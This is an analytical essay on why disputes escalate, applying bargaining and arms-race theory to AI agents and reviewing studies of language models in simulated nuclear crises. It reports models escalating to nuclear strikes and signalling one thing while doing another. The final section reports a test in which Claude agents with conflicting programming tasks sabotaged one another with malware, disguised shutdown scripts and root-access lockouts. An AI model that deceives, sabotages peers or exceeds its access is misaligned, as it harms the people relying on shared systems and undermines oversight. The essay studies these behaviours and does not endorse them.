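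OpenAI believes that the habit of collaborating came from training in which agents delegate work to one another, and it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training need not make them worse at pooling facts held by different agents, as long as they learn to question a peer's orders without ignoring its evidence.

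## Why disputes escalate when both sides would prefer a deal

Bargainers who know everything about each other, as Nash assumed, never need to carry out their threats. Yet real disputes often end in wars, strikes and lawsuits that leave everybody worse off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with rational leaders fight such wars. Fighting destroys value, so two states would both do better by agreeing in advance to the division they expect a fight to produce. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that both preferred, not only that each hoped to gain from fighting.

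### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it otherwise, and the fight costs them c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. These are their disagreement payoffs, and both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share x with

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A would win 60% of the time and fighting would cause each side losses of 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses, so the more destructive the fight, the more deals both sides would prefer to it. Making A stronger moves the range upwards but doesn't close it, so an imbalance of power can't explain a war by itself.

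The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the stake as finely as they wish. It also depends on what each side believes about p. If B thinks A would win only 30% of the time, B will concede at most 0.4. A still insists on at least 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both.

### Strength and resolve that one side hides

B's mistaken belief itself needs explaining. Two rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of p, so A must know something that B doesn't. If A told B, they would both see a deal that suits them. Fearon argues that each side also has a reason to misstate what it knows. A would like to look strong whether or not it is, so B learns nothing when A says that it is strong. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia warned that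 it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the warning had little effect on what German leaders believed.

A fight can start even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and that fighting would cost A 0.1, but only B knows whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. B will concede up to 0.7 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if it is high. In the last column, A believes there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high.

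| A's demand | A's payoff if B's cost is low | A's payoff if B's cost is high | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 (B accepts) | 0.7 (B accepts) | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 (B fights) | 0.9 (B accepts) | 0.74 |

A does better by demanding 0.9 and accepting a 40% risk of a fight. B could announce its cost of fighting beforehand, but it would claim a low cost whether or not that was true. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would not, such as mobilising troops. Such actions often deter bluffers because they carry a real risk of war, so even an honest signal can start a fight.

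Sometimes telling the truth would give up an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan that used it. Revealing the plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have helped Russia counter it. An agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software is in a similar position, because the rival can fix the flaw as soon as it learns about it.

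### Promises that would not last

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate the way it helps players of the prisoner's dilemma, because whoever is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

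Suppose that A wins 75% of the fights it starts and 45% of those that B starts, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack if it has to concede more than 0.55, so no split satisfies both. In general, no deal can hold if the advantage of striking first (here 0.3) is greater than the total cost of fighting (here 0.2). Fearon doubts that this happens often, since the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error about everything else.

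A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the disputed asset yields 1 unit per round forever and the discount factor is 0.9, so the asset is worth 10 in total. The winner of a fight keeps the asset, and B loses 1 unit by fighting. B would win now with probability 70%, but A will be stronger from the next round on, and B's chance will fall to 40%. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B. If B waits, A will concede only what B could get by fighting later, which is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, or 2.7 at today's value. Even if A hands over the full unit from the current round, B gets only 3.7 by waiting, which is less than the 6 it expects from attacking now.

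A would happily promise B more than this in order to avoid a war, but once A is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's model B attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later. B doesn't have to fear an attack. What it fears is the peace that it would have to accept from a stronger A. Such shifts could come much faster between AI agents than between states, since a firm can replace its agent's model overnight.

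Fearon also considers stakes that the parties cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne, which two dynasties disputed before the Franco-Prussian War. This explanation is less convincing, because one side can usually pay the other or the two can draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), points out that the loser of a lottery has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so, and then the trouble is again a promise that would not last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

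### How a dispute grows

Fearon's model treats fighting as a single decision, but many disputes escalate, with each side answering the other by doing something more harmful. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses how this can happen between states that want only to be safe. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, and they respond in kind. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997), the severity of the problem depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. They often can't with software, where the same capability can serve both purposes. For example, an agent might obtain the power to revoke other agents' access in case one of them deletes its files, but it could also use that power to lock everybody else out.

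Fearon objects that the security dilemma doesn't explain why the two sides fail to negotiate. If a state arms itself without foreseeing that its neighbour will attack in response, it lacks information that the neighbour could have provided. The dilemma is therefore better seen as aggravating the problems of hidden information and unreliable promises than as a separate cause of war.

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who served in a Quaker ambulance unit in the First World War, described the spiral with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, they change over time according to

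dx/dt = ky − αx + g
dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure how much cost and fatigue restrain it, and g and h measure its grievances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the two sides' arms levels settle only if restraint outweighs reaction (αβ > kl). When α, β, g and h all equal 1 and k = l, each side's level settles at 1/(1 − k).

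| Strength of reaction (k) | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | None; both levels grow without limit |

This is the formula that gave the number of agents a bad idea reaches, with k in place of R. Only the products matter for stability, so a side that reacts weakly can keep the dispute stable even if the other reacts strongly. If one side's reaction is 2 and the other's is 0.3, the product is 0.6, and they settle at 7.5 and 3.25. Grievances change those levels but not whether they settle. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggression is defensiveness, which in his equations means a high k or l.

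Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. He estimated that goodwill between the two alliances could have offset about £195 million of spending a year. They spent £199 million in 1909, just above that level, and £289 million by 1913. The model fit the data very well, but there were only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that domestic pressures could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival, and that later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind.

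Smith also quotes Richardson as saying that the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That could fit some automated agents better than governments, though how language models behave in a crisis is an empirical question, which the next section covers. Richardson's estimate implies that spending above the threshold doubled about every eleven months. If two agents reacted as strongly per minute as those alliances did per year, their excess over the threshold would double every 57 seconds.

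A stable dispute can become unstable if the agents react faster while restraint still depends on a person who checks the logs once a day. The product of the reaction rates, kl, can then exceed the product of the restraint rates, αβ, even though neither agent has become more hostile. If reactions and restraint sped up by the same factor, the dispute would stay stable.

The dollar auction shows how a series of sensible steps can lead to a bad outcome. In this game, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives the example of a player who has bid 95 cents and whose rival has bid a dollar. Quitting would lose the player 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 would lose only 5 cents, so the player bids again, and the rival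 then reasons in the same way.

Even bidders who calculate well can compete away everything they stood to gain. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that in equilibrium the bidders never pay more than a dollar in total on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. But in some equilibria, two bidders competing alone use up the whole value of the prize, so together they gain nothing on average.

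### Racing to commit

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its ability to back down, as the committed driver does in Chicken. He also explained how a side can use a threat it would never carry out on purpose. Suppose each side would lose 20 by conceding and 100 in a fight. Neither can credibly threaten to fight. But either can take a step that carries a 10% chance of setting off a fight by accident, because its average loss from that risk is only 10 and the step may persuade the other side to concede. If each side takes four such steps, the chance of a fight reaches 57%.

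In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that AI agents will compete to commit first. Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, since learning this could only give it a reason to yield. But the less the agents know about each other, the more likely their commitments are to clash.

Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Each believes that the other will accept an even split, and is 80% sure that it would settle for 30. Each therefore expects to get 56 on average by demanding 70, which is better than a certain 50. Both demand 70 and get nothing, because their beliefs were wrong, even though each made the best choice given those beliefs. Clifton classes such cases as miscoordination and notes that rational agents don't necessarily predict each other's strategies correctly.

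Disputes can also escalate when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

People seldom manage to bind themselves so firmly. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't have kept it up. Software could keep up a threat like this if somebody wrote it into code that nobody could later change.

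### Would more capable agents find the deal?

A simple counterargument is that very capable agents would know fighting is wasteful and so would find some way to avoid it. There are technical reasons to take this seriously. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the negotiators need to know. With such a method, Japan could have proved its strength in 1904 without giving away its plan.

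Verification would also help in the earlier example, where A didn't know B's cost. If A could check, it would demand 0.9 when the cost was high and 0.7 when it was low, averaging 0.82 without fighting. But B might not agree to an inspection. If A had put the chance of a high cost at only 40%, it would have demanded the safer 0.7, so a B with a high cost would lose 0.2 by revealing it. Refusing can look like an admission of a high cost, though, and Clifton notes that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough to make everyone disclose.

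Inspectable code can make promises reliable too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. The program is fragile because it requires identical code, but more flexible versions look for proof that the other program will cooperate.

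Reading each other's code helps the players cooperate because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from bargaining, in which several deals would be better than fighting for both sides, but each side prefers a different one. Reading code doesn't settle whether two agents should split 100 units evenly or 70 to 30. Fast communication has a similar limit. It should let two players in a stag hunt agree to hunt the stag, but it doesn't make a claim more believable if a liar would also make it.

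Agents may also become able to fight before they can verify anything about one another. Clifton expects this to be most likely early on, when an agent that redesigned itself to be more transparent could fall behind a rival. Present-day language models are hard to verify because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that even their developers only partly understand. Partial progress could even do harm, because if threats become somewhat more credible while agents remain unsure about one another, agents may make more threats and carry out more of them.

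All of this assumes that agents dislike fighting at least as much as Fearon's states do. Training could change that by rewarding an agent for beating its opponents instead of for its own score. If A and B each count half of the other's loss as their own gain, the range of 0.5 to 0.7 shrinks to about 0.57 to 0.63. If they count all of it, the range disappears because the game is then zero-sum.

Theorists disagree mostly about bargaining. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones just often enough that the other side doesn't gain by making them. If an even split of 100 is fair and the other side demands 60, an agent following this policy accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than 50 on average, so a rival that understands the policy has no reason to demand 60, whether or not it tries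 to commit first.

DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the rival takes the policy into account. A rival that committed to 60 before learning of the policy will not, and that rival may have had good reason to expect most agents to give in. The policy would also work if nearly all capable agents adopted it independently, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect that. Agents with different histories will have met different opponents, so what worked best for one may not have worked best for another.

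*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposes making conflicting commitments less destructive instead. Each side commits to about half the pie and destroys part of the other's share in proportion to any overlap between their demands. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie rather than all of it. Within days, though, its author found a possible flaw. An agent following the rule would do better by making an exception for rivals that committed before they could know about the exception, and such exceptions would again reward committing early.

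Nobody in this exchange treats war between advanced AI systems as the likely outcome. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. They reject only the claim that intelligence guarantees a deal, and they seem to be right. A guarantee would require agents to verify one another before they commit or to share an idea of fairness, and greater intelligence doesn't ensure either.

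*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when it is worth trying to prevent such conflicts. The work would be unnecessary if capable agents avoided costly fights anyway, or if making an AI system do what its principal wants were enough to prevent fights the principal would regret. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward spite and giving human overseers guidance on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to discourage. (A later section covers safe Pareto improvements and other remedies.) A principal could go further and forbid its agent to make any irrevocable commitment without approval. This rule requires no theory of fair bargaining, but the agent would sometimes have to concede to rivals that are free to commit.

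## How language models escalate in simulated crises

Language models may not behave like the rational opponents in the theory of escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early test in which models governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. In each run, one model played all eight countries, and a separate copy of GPT-3.5 described the consequences of their actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios.

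All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, where no country had attacked another. No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days, and the countries steadily built up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, none by GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 7% by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. GPT-4-Base's output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one attack.

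These models are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Nobody has established the cause. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because they learn from scholarship on international relations, which covers escalation more than de-escalation, but they did not test this. Their game also gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order, so even the neutral scenario included a source of conflict. League and Dawson ran their own wargame between AI players for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) and still regard the source of the escalation as unknown.

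### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each model began a turn by assessing the crisis and its opponent's honesty and forecasting the opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

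In 95% of games, both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model went further. Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
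| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may overstate the use of nuclear weapons because it includes threats to destroy cities. These threats rank above a limited strike on the escalation ladder, even though they don't involve launching a weapon.

Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where little was at stake. On the middle rungs, it escalated further than it had signaled 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about as often overall, but in games without a deadline it mostly promised restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate.

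Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent chose a milder action on the next turn after 27% of them, and held steady or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that threats provoke more often than they deter, but the count is weak evidence for this because it doesn't separate opponents that escalated from those that held steady, and GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats. A fair test would also need to measure how often opponents chose milder actions when nobody had threatened them. Actions at the level of a nuclear strike or above did no better than threats, with milder replies in 4 of 28 cases.

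Models sometimes became less violent, but none chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

### What deadlines changed

Some scenarios set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns. The next table gives each model's wins against the other two.

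| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind Claude on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The same logic applies in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 struck.

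The reversal is striking but rests on very few games. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 each for Claude's change and GPT-5.2's. The two changes also overlap, because GPT-5.2 won three of the four games that Claude lost under a deadline.

A larger problem is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The open-ended games concerned the trust of allies or the rise of a rival power. In one deadline scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, each side was told that defeat would mean the end of the regime and that it had to consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two. Payne also mentions earlier rounds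 in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. That would suggest the deadline was the cause, but the tournament's list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars were accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of raising that action by one to three rungs, and it disclosed the accident only to that model. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of battlefield nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 was more restrained than the first table suggests, but it had climbed to within three rungs of the top in a game where accidents were common. In Schelling's account of risky threats, that kind of step is dangerous in itself.

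### A game that rewarded force

Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation, because a player who chose a mild action against a forceful one lost territory, and territory decided the winner. This made the game zero-sum, with no bargaining range of the kind Fearon described, so the results can't show whether these models would accept a deal that left both sides better off than fighting.

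The rules don't fully explain the models' choices, though. The smallest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint, scored −5 on a scale that ran up to 1,000, while returning to the starting positions scored 0. No model ever chose the gesture, although it would have meant losing almost no territory. The scenario texts may have discouraged it, since several warned that a leader who looked weak would lose allies or invite new challenges.

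The set-up also encouraged some of the behaviour that Payne attributes to the models' personalities. The briefing called one country's leader "unpredictable" and "cunning", so it isn't surprising that Gemini, in that role, described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that the models swapped sides and still behaved differently from one another. That is a good reason to believe that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would act with a blander briefing. Similarly, Payne calls the deception spontaneous because nobody told the models to deceive, but the game required a public signal and a private action every turn, which made the possibility hard to miss.

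Developers have since replaced all three models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the paper appeared. The win rates are best read as results for those versions in those seven scenarios.

### Whether simple changes reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control much of this behaviour without technical skill. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In some runs they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In others they added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

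| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to plan with unintended reactions in mind | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced escalation a lot, and nuclear strikes fell from an average of 0.08 per country per run to zero. Telling the model what scholars know about escalation had little effect.

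Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but testing one small model is not enough to support that conclusion. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its starting escalation score was 6.37, below GPT-4's 9.78 and far below GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the same scenario. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version.

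A low escalation score isn't necessarily a good result for a country. The study did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, and all eight ran the same model with the same added prompt. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained while its opponents were not, and it lost every time. A prompt that reduces escalation among eight copies of one model could therefore hurt a country that adopted it alone. Testing this would require giving the prompt to only one side.

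### How much the answers vary

Payne's tournament is too small to separate a model's tendencies from chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simple questions and a much larger sample, about 380,000 answers from eight models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

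Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

The answers were often unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek gave the same answer five times on only 25% of prompts, and most of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72%, but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency is no sign of restraint. (The models ran at temperature 1, which adds some variation by design. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that a lower setting would reduce it.)

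The models' choices depended more on which state they were advising than on how the prompt was worded. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences to the prompt that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the idea of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some differences between states may be reasonable, since governments have different policies on nuclear weapons. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

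Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. This was an informal blog experiment, and the pattern did not appear in the related Opus 5.5, but it does show that the opponent's identity can still affect what newer models decide.

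### One model in three tests

The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use is less reassuring when compared with the results of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). In that test, a model advised the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over a resource. The model read a description of nine rounds of rising tension, then chose a move for the tenth and last. Launching won the game immediately, and the other side couldn't retaliate. The prompt included the leadership's expectation that it would win but no mention of casualties. The table shows how often three of the nine models launched, with 30 runs for each figure.

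| Model | When losing | When level | When winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative, because a side that was winning easily had no need to launch. Small changes to the prompt could also have large effects. An instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate in that column from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, and the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in all four languages that Touchent tried.

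In the other two studies, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs and chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. A single "nuclear launch rate" for GPT-5.2 would mean very little, because the two studies set up the decision so differently. In Touchent's game, a model had every reason to launch and risked nothing by doing so, while Jensen and colleagues' questions described realistic crises and had no winner. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

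Payne's results fall between these two, and look less extreme when counted by decision instead of by game. Payne's figures imply that 28 to 70 of the three models' 658 choices (4–11%) were at the level of a limited nuclear strike or above. The proportion of games with such a choice is much higher because each game includes many decisions. Suppose two sides make 16 decisions each, about as many as in an average game, and choose a nuclear strike 2% of the time. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one strike would be 48%. Decisions in a real crisis wouldn't be independent, but a low rate per decision can still make a nuclear strike far too likely over a long dispute.

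### Comparisons with human players

Few studies have tested people and models on the same crisis. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president about a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, they responded to a misfire by an American AI weapon that caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of six in the same game.

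The teams and the models could each choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some respects. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne cites the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, which overstates these mixed results.

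The models also simulated individual people poorly. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

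The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether people would have been slower to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues say that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, and they cite research by Emery which found that older computer-assisted wargames led to nuclear use more often than games between people, but these were different games. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. That comparison is unfair to the models because a leader in a real crisis has far more to fear than a player in a game. The right comparison would be with people playing Payne's game under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either, partly because experts disagree so much that a useful baseline would need many experts.

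### From games to real use

None of these researchers proposes letting a language model launch nuclear weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions at all. Elbaum and Panter describe a more likely use, in which a staff officer gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer might never act on a suggested nuclear threat, but seeing one on every list of options could make such threats seem more normal. None of the games described here measured how a model's advice changes what people decide.

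Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames are useful for exposing failures but can't establish that a system is safe. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's benchmark answers, for example, could have concluded that it almost never chooses nuclear use, but one differently worded game refuted that. Matlin also warns that when a language model decides what happens after each move, the escalation may come from that model rather than from the models being tested. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide what happened in the games for every model they tested.

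The numbers are even less informative about commercial agents, whose disputes involve smaller stakes and often leave room for a deal. A company could still use the method to test its own agents. Because they will often negotiate against a deadline, the company could run the same dispute with and without one, changing nothing else. That would isolate the deadline's effect, which Payne's tournament could not do. Jensen and colleagues add that the test should use the complete system, since a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model alone in a benchmark.

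## How software agents with incompatible tasks sabotage one another

The models in the crisis games knew they had a rival, and the rules rewarded them for beating it. Anthropic instead tested agents that had ordinary programming work to do and didn't know other agents were present. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to move the same program from Python to a different language each (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

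The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked.

### From interference to sabotage

An agent that installs a new software version on a machine may later find a different version running there. The cause could be a crash, another agent with different instructions, or an attacker. Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, but the other agents were only trying to finish their own tasks.

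The agents then began to protect their work, which led to a version of the security dilemma. Suppose the Rust agent sets up a watchdog, a small program that checks which version is running and restores the Rust version if it is gone. If the TypeScript agent does the same, each watchdog keeps undoing the other agent's work, and both agents see further evidence of hostility. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to get past its rival's watchdog by making its Rust program report that it was the TypeScript version.

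Many agents went on to sabotage one another outright. They disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code that seemed to belong to another agent. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its shutdown script as a system health monitor.

The agents also had root access (full control of the shared machine), so any of them could end the contest by blocking the others from logging in. A Mythos Preview agent considered this and noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", apparently thinking that the other accounts might belong to people. But it also worried that an endless fight would leave the program unusable. An agent in that position can't easily tell whether it would be locking out a rival program or the engineer who has come to fix the problem.

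### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What it required |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | None of these happened within four hours |

Agents that reached a truce did so by leaving messages in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. Once they understood that their rivals had conflicting orders, many apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". The researchers had not set up a channel for messages, but the agents could have left them in the shared files from the start.

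Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120) in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

With 120 runs, chance alone could shift Mythos 5's figure by only a few percentage points. But these were 120 repeats of one situation, so they reveal little about how often the model would make peace in a different kind of dispute. (A later section covers tests in which agents with a shared budget cancelled their colleagues' jobs.)

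### Peace after a lockout

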